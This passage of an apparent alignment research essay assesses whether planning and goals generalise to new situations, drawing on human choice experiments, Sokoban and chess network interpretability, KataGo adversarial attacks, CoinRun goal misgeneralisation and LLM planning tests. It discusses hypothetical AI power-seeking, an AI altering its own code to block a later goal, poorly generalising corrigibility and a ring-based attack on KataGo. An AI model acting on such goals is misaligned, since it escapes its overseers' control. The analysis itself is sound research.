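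Suppose a woman has a budget that buys up to £100 in a red account, up to £50 in a blue one, or any mixture. She takes £20 in red and £40 in blue. Next time the rates are reversed, and she takes £40 in red and £20 in blue. Both times, she could have bought her other choice with 80% of the budget and used the rest to get more money in either account. If she prefers more money to less, no set of preferences fits both choices, so her consistency score is 0.8. Someone whose choices never conflict scores 1.

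The average score was 0.88. Younger, richer and better-educated people tended to score higher, and so did men. After allowing for differences such as income and education, Choi and colleagues found that people one standard deviation more consistent than others had 15% to 19% more household wealth. Consistent choices may help people build wealth, or something else may make people both more consistent and wealthier.

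Most people are therefore roughly coherent when they make a string of similar choices about money. This supports the weak form of Yudkowsky's claim, that people approximately weigh outcomes. But it is little evidence about coherence across contexts, because all 25 choices had the same form. Someone who scores 1 may still value her health quite differently at dinner than at the doctor's.

### Ravens

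If choosing by outcomes is as simple as Yudkowsky thinks, other animals may do it too, even in tasks their ancestors never faced. In 2017, Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath reported that ravens do, although ravens don't use tools or barter in the wild. The researchers taught five ravens to open a box of food with a particular tool, and to swap a token for food. Then they took the box away and offered the ravens a tray with the tool and several useless objects. They brought the box back 15 minutes later or, in another test, 17 hours later. The ravens usually picked the tool, and often did so even when a small piece of food was on the tray. The ravens did similarly well with the token.

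Johan Lind answered in 2018 by simulating ravens that can't represent the future. A simulated raven stores a value for each response to each object, and an object that has often led to food becomes rewarding in itself. In training, the tool had led to food many times and the other objects never had, so the simulated ravens preferred the tool. Their choices closely matched those of the real birds.

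Lind's simulation shows that the experiment can't rule out that ravens learn this way, though it doesn't prove that they do. A devaluation test could help. After watching through a window while someone permanently sealed the box, a raven that was planning would leave the tool on the tray, while one that had merely come to like the tool would take it. Until a test like this gives a clear result, ravens are weak evidence that planning carries over to new environments in animals other than humans.

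### Which of the three claims do humans support?

There is a good case that people can reason from means to ends in new environments. They do so about orbits, tumours and wheels, and habit or blind copying can't explain all of it. How well they do depends on whether their predictions are right, and most of what goes into those predictions comes from other people. Ngo is also partly right about similarity, since people often don't use a solution until they notice that two problems are alike. The evidence here can't settle whether he is right about reflection, because none of these experiments prevented reflection while leaving people time to plan.

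Human success in new environments is weaker evidence for the claim about use. The same creature plans at one moment and follows a stored policy at another, depending on how much practice it has had and how much time it has. That may well be efficient, as it was for the animal that had to jump before the snake struck, but it means we can't infer how someone makes everyday decisions from their success on a hard problem.

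The Moon landing doesn't show that anyone had a single goal. About 400,000 people worked on the programme, for wages or prestige, or out of curiosity or rivalry with the Soviet Union. Managers, contracts and a deadline coordinated their work, and each person could want other things outside it.

Individuals often don't pursue the goals they say they have, either. Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran (2006) combined 47 experiments in which researchers had changed people's intentions, for instance to exercise more. A medium-to-large change in intention led to only a small-to-medium change in behaviour. People also fail to pursue goals they have paid for, which is hard to explain if they never wanted what they said they wanted. *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (2006), by Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier, studied members of American health clubs who had chosen a monthly contract of over $70. These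 members went so seldom that each visit cost them more than $17, when they could have bought a ten-visit pass at $10 a visit. Members who knew they preferred resting to being fit would have bought the pass or nothing.

These members could plan, and the contract made sense for someone who was going to exercise three times a week, but they wrongly predicted what they would want when the time came. Yudkowsky would probably call this one of the ways humans are broken, and expect a more capable mind to have fewer such faults. He may be right, but he can't infer that from humans, whose ability to plan has carried over much further than any one of their goals has.

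## Does the pattern need reflection in order to carry over?

In the log of 14 September, Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether people need to reflect on their consequentialist structure for it to work in a new environment. Reflection could help in two ways. A chess player might notice that she is less careful with money than with her moves, and start to think ahead about spending as she does at the board. Reflection would then get her to use an ability she already has. She might also ask what she wants the money for, and decide that she cares more about a secure old age than the clothes she keeps buying. This would make her goals more consistent, but it need not make her any better at planning.

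### Using a skill in a new case

The robot's search program plans on new maps without reflecting. But people often know a method and don't think to use it, like the students who could apply the fortress story to the tumour only after a hint. Someone who reflects can sometimes think of the method without being given a hint.

Yudkowsky's position suggests the reply that reflection can't help unless some pattern of thought already generalises without it. When a person in a new environment reflects on her reasoning, her reflection is also reasoning done in that environment. If no reasoning worked there until she had reflected on it, she would first have to reflect on her reflection, and so on without end.

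The reply refutes a stronger claim than Ngo made, that reflection explains everything that carries over. Ngo also allowed for strong similarity. He could say that reflection is the pattern that works unaided, and that it works because the mind it examines hardly changes. If an astronaut has learned on the ground that she gets careless when she is tired, this will also be true in orbit. On this version of Ngo's view, reflection is the general pattern, and planning carries over to new areas because people reflect.

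So the reply mostly moves the question to whether planning or reflection comes first. The man who eats before he goes shopping does so because he predicts that he will then buy fewer biscuits. This is means-end reasoning about himself, so he must be able to plan before he can change his own habits on purpose. That favours Yudkowsky, since an agent that could observe its own faults but couldn't plan would have no way of choosing a remedy.

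Yudkowsky nevertheless attributes human intelligence partly to reflection. On 8 September he described how our ancestors, competing to outwit each other, might have evolved the ability to model other minds and then applied it to their own. He said this contributed greatly to making their intelligence general. Two days later, in a comment on Ngo's summary, he wrote that awareness of concepts like utility functions has only a very slight effect on how effective people are, because "humans have very poor reflectivity". Both could be true, since having some model of one's own mind may matter far more than knowing decision theory. But if people reflect as badly as he thinks and still plan well in unfamiliar environments, explicit reflection is unlikely to be the main reason they can.

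### Making goals consistent

Two years after the debate, Ngo described in *Value systematization* (2023) how an agent's goals might become broader if it comes to treat its old values as special cases of a simpler value with a wider scope. He compares this to physics, where Newton's mechanics became a special case of general relativity. His clearest human example is the utilitarian, who starts with much the same moral feelings as other people and ends up caring mainly about maximising welfare. Someone who once valued honesty for its own sake may decide that only its effects matter, and begin to lie whenever lying is useful.

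An AI might do something similar. Suppose training has taught it to be curious, to want access to more tools and to stockpile resources. It might come to see all of these as examples of gaining power over the world, and then seek power in situations unlike any in its training. Ngo thinks a new situation could prompt this reflection, much as a politician may think seriously about what to do with power only after winning an election.

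This would carry a single goal into new contexts, but Ngo doesn't expect it to happen everywhere. Agents are also somewhat reluctant to give up the values they already have, which he calls conservatism. People systematise their moral views much more than their taste in food. Ngo expects early general AI to be more conservative than people, because a neural network has far more capacity and data than a brain, so it has less need for simple values. Training can even make a value narrower. If an AI that wants resources in general is trained further in settings where money is the only resource, it may end up wanting only money.

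One commenter on *Value systematization* asked why a mind would replace its values. An agent that loves Alice and Bob may find it efficient to work for a better economy, but it would still be doing so for them. The commenter thought that people come to value such things for their own sake because they forget why they began, which an ideal agent would never do. Ngo replied that the original values are often too vague to keep. If two of a person's moral rules conflict, she may have no procedure for choosing between them, and a simpler value would give her one.

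Another commenter suggested that she could also add an exception, deciding that one rule takes priority in situations of this kind, and compared this to chess experts, whose rules become more detailed and gain more exceptions as they improve. A few exceptions take less memory than a general principle, but a long list takes more, as with the robot on the grid. An agent with little memory that keeps running into conflicts therefore has the most reason to systematise. This supports Ngo's guess about AI, although training may favour short descriptions even when a network has room for long ones.

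### Do preferences about outcomes win?

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, distinguishes preferences about how the world ends up from other preferences, such as those about what happens along the way. According to what he calls the internal competition argument, an agent with both kinds will reflect on them until the preferences about outcomes override the rest. Byrnes thinks the argument is probably wrong, or at least overstated. A person who sincerely wants to be a good friend will apply all her intelligence to being one, so the other preferences need not work the way some people imagine, as rules that an AI obeys grudgingly while it searches for loopholes.

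Jeremy Gillen, another alignment researcher, commented that he would put the argument differently. He thinks preferences about one's own acts need extra machinery to reach a successor. An AI that objects to committing murder itself won't necessarily build a successor that shares the objection, whereas an AI that wants more people to live will build a successor that wants this too. Similarly, a man who can't bear to kill a chicken may still buy one from the butcher, but not if he wants fewer chickens killed. An agent might also lose preferences about its own acts as it modifies itself, because changing oneself is much like building a successor.

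Ryan Greenblatt, who also works on alignment, objected that this may be true of disgust but isn't true of integrity. He argued that if an employer asked an honest person to design her own successor and make it honest, she would try. He found it bizarre that someone would keep a norm she endorses but not pass it on, since her future self is also a successor. Gillen agreed that the instructions and assumptions in this example would be enough to pass the norm on.

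Byrnes pointed out that some preferences pass easily to a successor even though they aren't only about the distant future. If an AI wants its user to have power eventually, its best plan might be to lock her up, gather as much power as it can and hand it over later. An AI that wants her to keep power throughout can't do this, and it has good reason to build successors that want the same. So Gillen's argument gives an agent a reason to hold preferences about the world rather than about its own acts, but it doesn't show that the agent will care only about the final outcome.

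A context-dependent goal, which guides an agent only in some situations, has a different problem, which is that the agent may try to block it while pursuing another goal. A man who wants to get up at six, but knows that at six he will want to sleep, puts his alarm clock on the far side of the room before going to bed. Another commenter argued that an AI with one utility function for some cases and a second for others would similarly have a reason, while using the first, to change its own code so that it never switched to the second. If so, the goal that survives might depend on which one the AI was using when it first became able to change itself.

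This doesn't have to happen if the agent values the arrangement as a whole. A barrister who works for a new client every month doesn't try to make herself permanently loyal to the current one, because she wants to be a barrister.

### A habit or a value?

In a discussion with Gillen, Matt MacDermott imagined training a model on hard research tasks while GPT-4 read its reasoning and rewarded it for thinking like the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber. He expected this to change which strategies the model considered, but not the goal it used to judge them. The model might pursue its goal competently and still overlook some good strategies that another model would try.

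Gillen replied that a capable researcher would probably find out. After six months of work and reading other people's results, it might notice that it rarely has certain kinds of ideas. It could then deliberately consider a wider range of ideas, or ask others how they come up with theirs and practise imitating them. But if training had made the style something like a goal, he thought the model might well keep it even after discovering that it hindered another goal.

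This is the clearest way reflection could widen consequentialist cognition. A model with a blind spot has a reason to correct it whatever the model is trying to achieve. But it must first notice the blind spot, and MacDermott's model could do so only because other researchers had published ideas it would never have had. Gillen also listed many ways training could produce the style, including habits, compulsions, biases in memory and respect for Schmidhuber. These could look the same during training and lead to different behaviour later, so a developer who sees only the style can't tell whether reflection would remove it.

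People endorse limits on themselves after reflection too. A gambler who asks a casino to ban him wants a rule he can't reconsider at the door because he has thought about the consequences. Gillen said that much of his own honesty consists of reasoning about whether the other person will end up better off, but that he also has soft rules, such as not crossing people's privacy boundaries, to stop himself rationalising something harmful.

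Rules like these serve outcomes, so an agent that trusted its own judgement more might drop them. A judge who thinks that everyone deserves a fair hearing, whatever comes of it, has no such reason to drop her rule. Reflection might lead her to extend it to people she dislikes, which would make her behaviour more consistent across contexts but no more directed at outcomes. The effect of reflection on an agent's goals therefore depends partly on the goals it started with.

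### What people do when they reconsider

In May 1952, at a conference in Paris, the economist Maurice Allais gave the statistician Leonard Savage some choices between imaginary gambles, and Savage's answers broke an axiom of his own theory. Savage thought it over, decided he had made a mistake and changed his answers.

The axiom is the sure-thing principle, which is closely related to Independence. Suppose a woman will draw one of 100 tickets and can choose between two gambles:

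| | Tickets 1–20 | Tickets 21–25 | Tickets 26–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe gamble | £10 | £10 | Same as the risky gamble |
| Risky gamble | £15 | £0 | Same as the safe gamble |

In one problem, the last 75 tickets pay £10 whichever gamble she picks, so the safe gamble guarantees her £10. In the other problem, they pay nothing. Under the principle, she should ignore those tickets, because her choice doesn't affect what they pay. They also cancel out when she compares expected utilities, so in both problems the safe gamble is better if 0.25 × U(£10) is greater than 0.20 × U(£15) + 0.05 × U(£0). If she takes the safe gamble in the first problem and the risky one in the second, she breaks the principle. Allais thought this pair of choices was reasonable.

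If reflection makes people coherent, others should do as Savage did. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested this in 1974 with 29 people, who made imaginary choices of this kind, read an argument against whatever they had done, and chose again. Breaking the principle was still the most common pattern. A larger experiment with 147 volunteers from the University of Osnabrück's database later repeated the test with real money:

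| First choices | Number of people | Argument they read | Number who then switched to the pattern it defended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke the principle | 60 | For the principle | 32 (53%) |
| Followed the principle | 87 | For Allais's view | 31 (36%) |

The argument for the principle persuaded a larger share of its readers, but about 41% of all participants broke the principle both before and after thinking about the arguments. The violations did become more systematic. At first, participants broke it in either direction about equally often, but afterwards 50 of the 61 who broke it did so in the way that Allais defended. Some of the switching may have been noise, since people often answer differently when they face the same gambles twice.

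Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck (2022) found a result more favourable to Savage. They first asked people which axioms they wanted their choices to follow, and 83% picked the sure-thing principle. Three-quarters of those people then broke it. When Nielsen and Rehbeck showed them the conflict, 34% changed their choices to fit the principle and 16% gave up the principle. So those who resolved the conflict were about twice as likely to keep the principle as to drop it, but roughly half left the conflict as it was.

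The difference may come from what people were thinking about. Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants endorsed a general rule before they saw any gambles, and many may have felt bound by it. In the other two experiments, people read how the argument applied to the gambles in front of them, and they were also considering the attraction of a guaranteed prize.

Stanovich and West (1999), in *Discrepancies Between Normative and Descriptive Models of Decision Making*, examined the idea, which they credit to Slovic and Tversky, that people follow a sound principle more often the better they understand it. They tested, among other things, whether people who are more inclined to reflect follow such principles more. This would usefully add to the other experiments, because a habit of reflection may have effects that ten minutes with an argument can't produce. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering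 Risk Aversion*, start from the possibility that people's first choices between gambles contain mistakes, and confront people with those choices to better measure what they want. Their approach makes most sense if people already have settled preferences for reflection to uncover, but some people in Osnabrück may have been forming their preferences as they read.

These experiments are weak evidence about whether people can plan, since someone who breaks the sure-thing principle is still choosing by predicted outcomes. The stakes were also small, with an average payment of about €13 in Osnabrück. Yudkowsky could fairly add that people who reflect poorly are a bad guide to what a better mind would do, but he would then have no human evidence that reflection leads to coherence.

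### Language models

Few experiments seem to compare a language model's preferences or goals before and after it deliberates about them. An experimenter would need to test the same model both times, because a model that reasons at length and one that answers immediately have usually been trained differently too. The model would face a set of choices, see the conflicts among its answers, and then face the same choices again. Some copies should repeat the choices without seeing the conflicts, to measure how much the answers change anyway. Others should read an argument for the opposite view, as in Osnabrück, because a model that agrees with whatever it last read would otherwise seem to have become more coherent.

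Even a clear result would leave out how people can keep the conclusions they reach, as Savage kept his new opinion after changing his mind. A language model that settles a conflict in one conversation normally starts the next with the same weights, so its conclusion is lost unless someone stores it or trains the model on it. Ngo's essay considers training that gradually builds a model's conclusions about its own values into its weights. To test that, an experimenter would have to train a model on its own deliberations and then check its choices in situations not covered in those deliberations.

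## Do trained game-playing agents keep planning in new situations, and towards which goal?

Small game-playing networks are much easier to study than people or language models. Researchers can inspect a network's internal activity while it plays, change it and see what the network does next. Nobody trained these networks to examine their own reasoning or goals, so if one plans well on an unfamiliar level, reflection probably isn't the reason.

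### Pushing boxes

In Sokoban, a puzzle game, the player pushes boxes around a walled room until each one is on a target. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner is stuck there, and one wrong push can make the level unsolvable.

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, used reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) to train a network on 900,000 Sokoban levels. They gave it no search program and no model of the rules. Its memory was laid out like the board, with a cell for each square, and it updated the whole memory several times before each move. After a billion steps of training, it solved 99% of levels it had never seen.

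Every training level had four boxes. On levels with seven, the network's success rate fell by only 3.5%, whereas the success rate of an earlier agent with built-in simulations of the future fell by 34%. The network also solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels when it had to wait a few steps before its first move. Waiting would not help a stored policy, because it has nothing left to compute.

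Guez and colleagues trained a smaller and a larger version of the network on just 10,000 levels. The smaller one did 33.5 percentage points worse on new levels than on its training levels, and the larger one only 6.5 points worse. So although Ngo points out that a large network has room to memorise, the extra room didn't lead to more memorising here. But the larger version also did about three times as much computation, which may have helped it to plan.

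All of this evidence is behavioural, so it could still be explained by the network having learned very good habits. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans inside the network. They used linear probes, which predict a fact from a weighted sum of the network's internal numbers. For each square, one probe predicted whether the agent would later push a box off it, and in which direction. Probes that used the agent's memory did far better than probes that used only the board.

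If we draw each guess as an arrow on its square, the arrows form routes from boxes to targets. The routes grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets until they meet. In some examples the agent started with an obvious route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one.

A probe can also detect information that a network never uses, so Bush and colleagues tested whether editing the agent's plans changed its behaviour. They made 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short route or a long one, and 200 more in which it could push a box by either. It normally took the short route. They then edited its memory, adding the pattern for "never" to squares on the short route and the pattern for a turn towards the long one. When they edited the last layer, the agent walked the long way in 98.8% of attempts and pushed the box the long way in 80.6%. With random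 patterns of similar strength, the figures were 27.8% and 4.1%.

The agent also formed plans in levels unlike those it was trained on, including levels with extra boxes or with walls that appeared and disappeared during play. These were selected examples, so we can't tell from them how often it succeeded.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, studied a network of the same design and could read its plan about 50 moves ahead. When they forced a poor plan on it and then stopped interfering, it usually formed a better plan and followed it, as a planner should when it meets a new obstacle.

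The agent also sometimes walked in a circle before touching a box, although every step cost it some reward. Its plan was worse than usual when a circle began and improved faster than usual during the circle. When the researchers made the agent wait for six steps at the start, about three-quarters of the early circles disappeared, so it had apparently learned to circle to give itself time to finish its plan. Something in the network must therefore respond to the state of its own plan. This is the closest any of these agents comes to reflection, but waiting until a plan is ready doesn't enable an agent to question the plan's goal.

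### How far the plans reach

The output stage of the Sokoban network accepts only boards of 10 by 10 squares. To try larger ones, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced that stage with probes that read the next move from the memory. They used a public collection of puzzles, many of them with more boxes than the agent had met in training:

| Size of level | Levels solved | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No larger than in training | 221 of 486 | 45% |
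| Larger in one dimension | 38 of 203 | 19% |
| Larger in both dimensions | 64 of 484 | 13% |

The agent faced unfamiliar kinds of puzzle even at the familiar size, so size explains only part of its difficulty. The researchers also built simple levels with one long zigzag path. The agent solved them up to 15 by 15 squares but failed at 16 by 16 and above, however long it waited before starting. A conventional search program wouldn't have a limit like this. Ngo expected an agent to fail at tasks much longer than those it trained on, and Yudkowsky expected its ability to extend somewhat beyond that length, so the result gives both some support.

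A later study, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), partly explains the limit. It found that most of the network's memory consists of "path channels", each of which holds one number for every square. A high number in a "down" channel, for instance, means that a box on that square will go down.

A few small sets of weights build the plan by copying high numbers from each square to the next one along the route. Walls produce negative numbers, which spread back along a route and erase it. If two good routes remain, the stronger one suppresses the weaker. In 2024 the researchers had found no sign that the network compared plans before choosing one, so this competition between routes makes its planning look closer to what programmers call search.

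When Taufeeque and colleagues erased what the 59 path channels had stored from earlier steps, the agent's success rate fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they erased the other 37 channels. They then multiplied the weights that extend routes by 1.4, which keeps long routes from fading, and the agent solved a level of 40 by 40 squares. The planning method could therefore extend routes further than the trained weights had allowed, although solving one level doesn't show how often the agent would succeed.

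Reinforcement learning can evidently produce a compact planner that nobody designed, which supports Yudkowsky's idea that training finds the simple pattern behind success. But the network's designers had chosen one that applies the same computation to every square, which makes larger boards easier. The pattern it learned is also specific to pushing boxes, so it couldn't plan a chess game or a shopping trip. Ngo could say that all Sokoban levels are strongly similar because they share the same rules, and these experiments wouldn't prove him wrong.

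### Finding the right move and playing another

Leela Chess Zero, a very strong chess engine, combines a neural network with a search program. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied how the network chooses moves without the search program. They picked 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker one did not.

In these puzzles, a probe predicted the move that the player should make after the opponent's reply, with 92% accuracy. The same method reached 15% on an untrained copy of the network. The researchers also replaced the network's information about the square where that future move would land with information from a slightly different position. The average effect of this change would lower a 50% probability of the right first move to 13%.

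In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found that the network can process positions up to seven moves ahead and considers several lines of play. How it does this varies a lot between positions. Jenner and colleagues had chosen hard puzzles because even strong human players judge many positions without calculating. Their result shows that the network can look ahead, but not how often it relies on looking ahead to choose a move.

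In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move a chess network would have chosen if it had stopped after each of its 15 layers. In 8,648 puzzles, the network would have played the winning move if stopped at an earlier layer, but its final output was a different move. Some of these puzzles were checkmates in two.

The look-ahead was still working in these positions, and interfering with it made the winning move even less likely. But 87% of the puzzles required a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. Its last layers tended to favour safe moves, which is sensible in most games. When Sandmann and colleagues shifted the network's internal activity so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change led the network to solve 519 that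 it had previously failed and fail 129 that it had previously solved, so the caution helps in some positions.

When the researchers ran the search that produces the network's training targets, it put 93% of its weight on the winning move, so the training objective doesn't explain the mistake. These positions had probably never come up in training, but the network's tendency to play cautiously carried over to them and overrode a correct plan. Similarly, people in Hardwick's experiment pressed the old key when they had to answer quickly.

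This is good evidence that the ability to plan is separate from its use. A researcher would overestimate how well the network plays these positions if they found only the look-ahead, and would think it couldn't solve them if they saw only its moves. The explanation is somewhat uncertain because the researchers measured caution with formulas borrowed from another chess program and tested the effects of caution on only one network.

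### When the planner misjudges the position

Leela's full engine recovers the forgotten moves if it searches for long enough, because the network evaluates the resulting positions well. In 97% of these puzzles, the network rated the position after the winning move higher than the position after the move it chose.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program specifically to beat KataGo, a Go program. It won more than 97% of games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength, even though it doesn't play Go well. In its best-known attack, it lets KataGo build a ring of stones and then surrounds the ring, which KataGo treats as safe until it is too late to save. The attack also beat other superhuman programs without further training, and human experts can learn to use it without a computer's help.

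KataGo still had the weakness after its developers trained it against the attack. Tom Tseng and colleagues then tried three defences in 2024: training on positions set up by hand, repeated rounds of attack and defence, and a different type of network. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with other versions of the ring.

Planning doesn't prevent this, because the program chooses moves using its network's estimates. Suppose the network estimates a 95% chance of winning if the program extends the ring and 80% if it defends it. The program extends the ring, as the expected-utility formula says it should. If the true chance after that move is 5%, the program has applied the formula correctly to a wrong estimate and made a terrible choice. Looking further ahead would help only if the search reached a position where the network's estimate reflected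 the danger.

The attacker had searched for positions that KataGo misjudges, much as each sequence in Legg's proof is built to defeat one particular predictor. Ordinary new situations aren't chosen to expose a planner's weaknesses, so we can infer little from KataGo's 97% loss rate about how often a planner would fail in them. The loss rate is more relevant to a system whose users or rivals have a reason to look for weaknesses.

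### The coin and the end of the level

An agent can also stay competent in a new situation but pursue a goal other than the one its developers meant to instil, which is called goal misgeneralisation. The standard example comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021), which used a simple video game called CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and monsters to reach a coin, which is worth 10 points and is the only thing that earns points.

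In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers put it in random places, the agent still got past the obstacles, but it often missed the coin and went on to the end. It had the same problem as the robot that headed for green, because going to the coin and going to the end had earned the same rewards in training.

Langosco and colleagues then trained a series of agents, varying how often the coin was in a random place. The more often the coin was placed randomly in training, the less often the trained agents ran past it. Rohin Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, got a similar result when they trained an agent with coins spread evenly over the rightmost 20% of each level. The agent could find coins anywhere in the level, including the 80% where it had never seen one.

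*CoinRun* (2023) reports another remedy, tested with agents trained on 100,000 levels with the coin at the right. The standard agent misgeneralised. Another agent used ACE, a method designed to make use of experience in new situations. It kept learning in levels with the coin elsewhere and came to pursue the coin, although it received no rewards there.

The original result shows that an agent can remain competent without pursuing the intended goal. It is often described as a planner with the wrong goal, but its behaviour alone doesn't show that it plans. It may have learned to run right and jump when something is in the way, which requires no goal. An experimenter could test this by starting the agent to the right of an exit it had learned to reach. If it turned round, it would be pursuing the exit, and if it kept running right, it would be following a habit.

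The Sokoban network is a milder case, but researchers have seen its plans. Training deducted 0.1 points for every step, so the network should have learned to value short routes. According to Taufeeque and colleagues, its path channels don't record a route's length. The network takes whichever route connects a box to a target first, which is usually the shorter one, and the researchers used this to make it choose the longer one. They call it a mesa-optimiser, a trained system that itself pursues a goal through internal reasoning. Its goal differs slightly from what training rewarded, which is harmless if the network is only used to push boxes.

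In 2021, a team at DeepMind trained agents on about 700,000 games in 4,000 generated worlds. The agents then managed many games they had not seen in training, including hide-and-seek. This was a good test of ability, but each agent received a description of its goal at the start of each game, so the experiment couldn't show which goal an agent would pursue in a new world if it weren't given one.

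### Do capabilities generalise further than alignment?

Nate Soares made a much broader claim in his 2022 essay *A central AI alignment problem*. He expects that once an AI's capabilities start to generalise really well, they will generalise further than its alignment, so the AI will be competent in situations where it no longer does what its developers intended.

His reason resembles Yudkowsky's. Many different training tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, and those lessons share a simple underlying structure that doesn't specify a goal. Feedback from the world also corrects mistakes about facts more reliably than it corrects goals. A robot with a wrong map will walk into walls whatever its goal is, but a robot that heads for green squares can be right about every wall and never discover that people wanted it to go somewhere else.

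Soares also appeals to evolution, which selected for reproduction and produced people who use contraception. Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, thinks this comparison is misleading because evolution shaped people's values only indirectly. It gave them a reward system, and each person then learned values from what that system reinforced. A man who loves cake wants what his brain has always rewarded, whether or not it helps him have children. Pope therefore thinks we should compare an AI's goals with its training rewards, as we would compare a person's values with what their brain rewarded. On that comparison, humans look much less like a failure of training.

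Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) gives a separate explanation for the sudden rise in human abilities. Before culture, nearly everything an individual learned died with them. Once people could pass it on, abilities grew far faster than genes could change. AI developers already keep what their systems learn, so Pope doesn't expect the same kind of jump. He also doubts that alignment generalises as a unit. He expects corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it, to generalise badly, ordinary values tolerably well, and ways of weighing values against each other very well.

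In *Alignment likely generalizes further than capabilities* (2024), Beren Millidge argues the reverse of Soares's claim, because judging is easier than doing. A diner who can't cook can still tell that a soup is too salty, and most people would recognise a cure for cancer as good although nobody knows how to make one. Language models also learn about human values from their training text, because people often write about what they want. He concludes that an AI that understands the world well enough to change it should already have a good idea of what people would like.

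One objection is that an AI can learn what people want without acting on it. The chess network gives this some support, since it found the winning move but played another. But it played that other move out of a habit that training had rewarded in ordinary games. Millidge could answer that if developers reward an AI often enough for acting on human values, doing so will become a habit too.

CoinRun shows that the failure Soares describes can happen in a small system. It doesn't show that capabilities generalise *further* than goals, because the researchers moved only the coin and kept the same kinds of obstacles as in training. This tested the agent's goal harder than its abilities. KataGo showed the opposite failure, playing disastrously while still choosing the moves it rated most likely to win. That isn't a fair comparison either, since its programmers had built the aim of winning into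 its search.

The experiments with varied coin positions somewhat favour Pope and Millidge. Once training distinguished the coin from the end of the level, the agent pursued the intended goal even in places where it had never seen a coin. Soares can reply that the researchers knew which two goals to separate. Developers of a system that acts in the real world may not think of the difference that matters, and a capable system could do a lot of harm before they notice it.

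None of these agents was trained on text about human values, so their results can't test Millidge's main argument. Nor can they test what Soares says about very general capabilities, because none of the agents can do anything outside its own kind of game. A fairer small-scale experiment would make the obstacles and the coin's position less familiar by measured amounts, and score separately how well the agent moves and what it moves towards. The scores would show whether its skill or its goal failed first under each kind of novelty.

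## Do language models plan in problems unlike those they were trained on?

In their first conversation, on 5 September 2021, Yudkowsky and Ngo drew different conclusions from GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had released the year before. GPT-3 was trained only to predict the next token of a text, but it could do some reasoning tasks. Yudkowsky described it as an interaction between "tons and tons of memorized shallow patterns" and very unlike what natural selection had built. He suspected that adding more layers would not be enough to produce a generally intelligent GPT-6. Ngo agreed that GPT-3 was unlike a human, but thought it was some evidence that a system can reason without being much of an agent. He said he would be significantly less optimistic if language models had needed training in complex reinforcement-learning environments before they could reason.

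OpenAI began to release a real GPT-6, called Astra, in September 2026. It credits research on reinforcement learning and alignment for the model as well as pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, so Astra can't show what adding layers alone would have done. From about 2024, developers had been rewarding models for reaching correct answers after long reasoning. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the newest models still did badly on simple puzzles of an unfamiliar kind if they had to answer without such reasoning. That fits Yudkowsky's suspicion. Ngo's optimism has lost some support, because the largest gains in planning came after developers added reinforcement learning.

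### The same puzzle in other words

Blocksworld is a puzzle about stacking blocks on a table. A hand can hold one block at a time and can only lift a block that has nothing on top of it. If the red block is on the blue one and the goal is the reverse, the hand has to lift the red block, put it on the table, lift the blue one and put it on the red one.

Researchers can disguise the puzzle by changing every name without changing the logic. "Pick up" might become "attack" or a random string of letters, and the description states the usual rules in the new words. Any plan that solves the disguised puzzle also solves the ordinary one once the original words are restored.

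To a conventional planning program, names are arbitrary labels, and one such program solved all 600 problems disguised with nonsense names in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024). A language model that works out what each action does from the stated rules should do nearly as well with nonsense names as with familiar ones. If it relies on having read many texts in which people unstack blocks, it should do much worse. The gap between its two scores therefore measures how much it relies on familiar words, although part of the gap may come from the effort of keeping nonsense names apart, which would slow a person down too. As a further check, *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* suggests giving the model a dictionary that translates the nonsense names. If the model can chain steps of reasoning, most of the gap should then disappear.

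*On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) tested GPT-3 and GPT-4 on 600 problems disguised with misleading words. GPT-3 solved none and GPT-4 solved 26. When the names were random strings instead, GPT-4 solved only 12. An updated version of *PlanBench* (2022) that includes GPT-4 concludes that the model's success on the undisguised problems probably came from matching patterns.

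In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, an early model that reasons at length before it answers. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) reports that it solved 97.8% of ordinary problems, 52.8% of those reworded with misleading words and 37.3% of those reworded with random strings. These results fit poorly with Yudkowsky's comparison with red and blue cars. New names don't change a puzzle's logic, just as new paint doesn't change a car's steering, yet o1-preview did much worse on the renamed problems. He could reply that it still had the basic ability, since it solved many of them and earlier models had solved almost none.

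The gap has since narrowed a great deal. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested models on much harder problems, with 45 newly generated tasks in each of eight domains, including Blocksworld, Sokoban and delivering packages by truck. The o1-preview puzzles had three to five blocks, whereas some of the new Blocksworld tasks had hundreds, with plans of over 1,000 steps. The models couldn't use any tools, and a separate program checked every plan.

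| System | Ordinary tasks solved, of 360 | Disguised tasks solved, of 360 | Drop |
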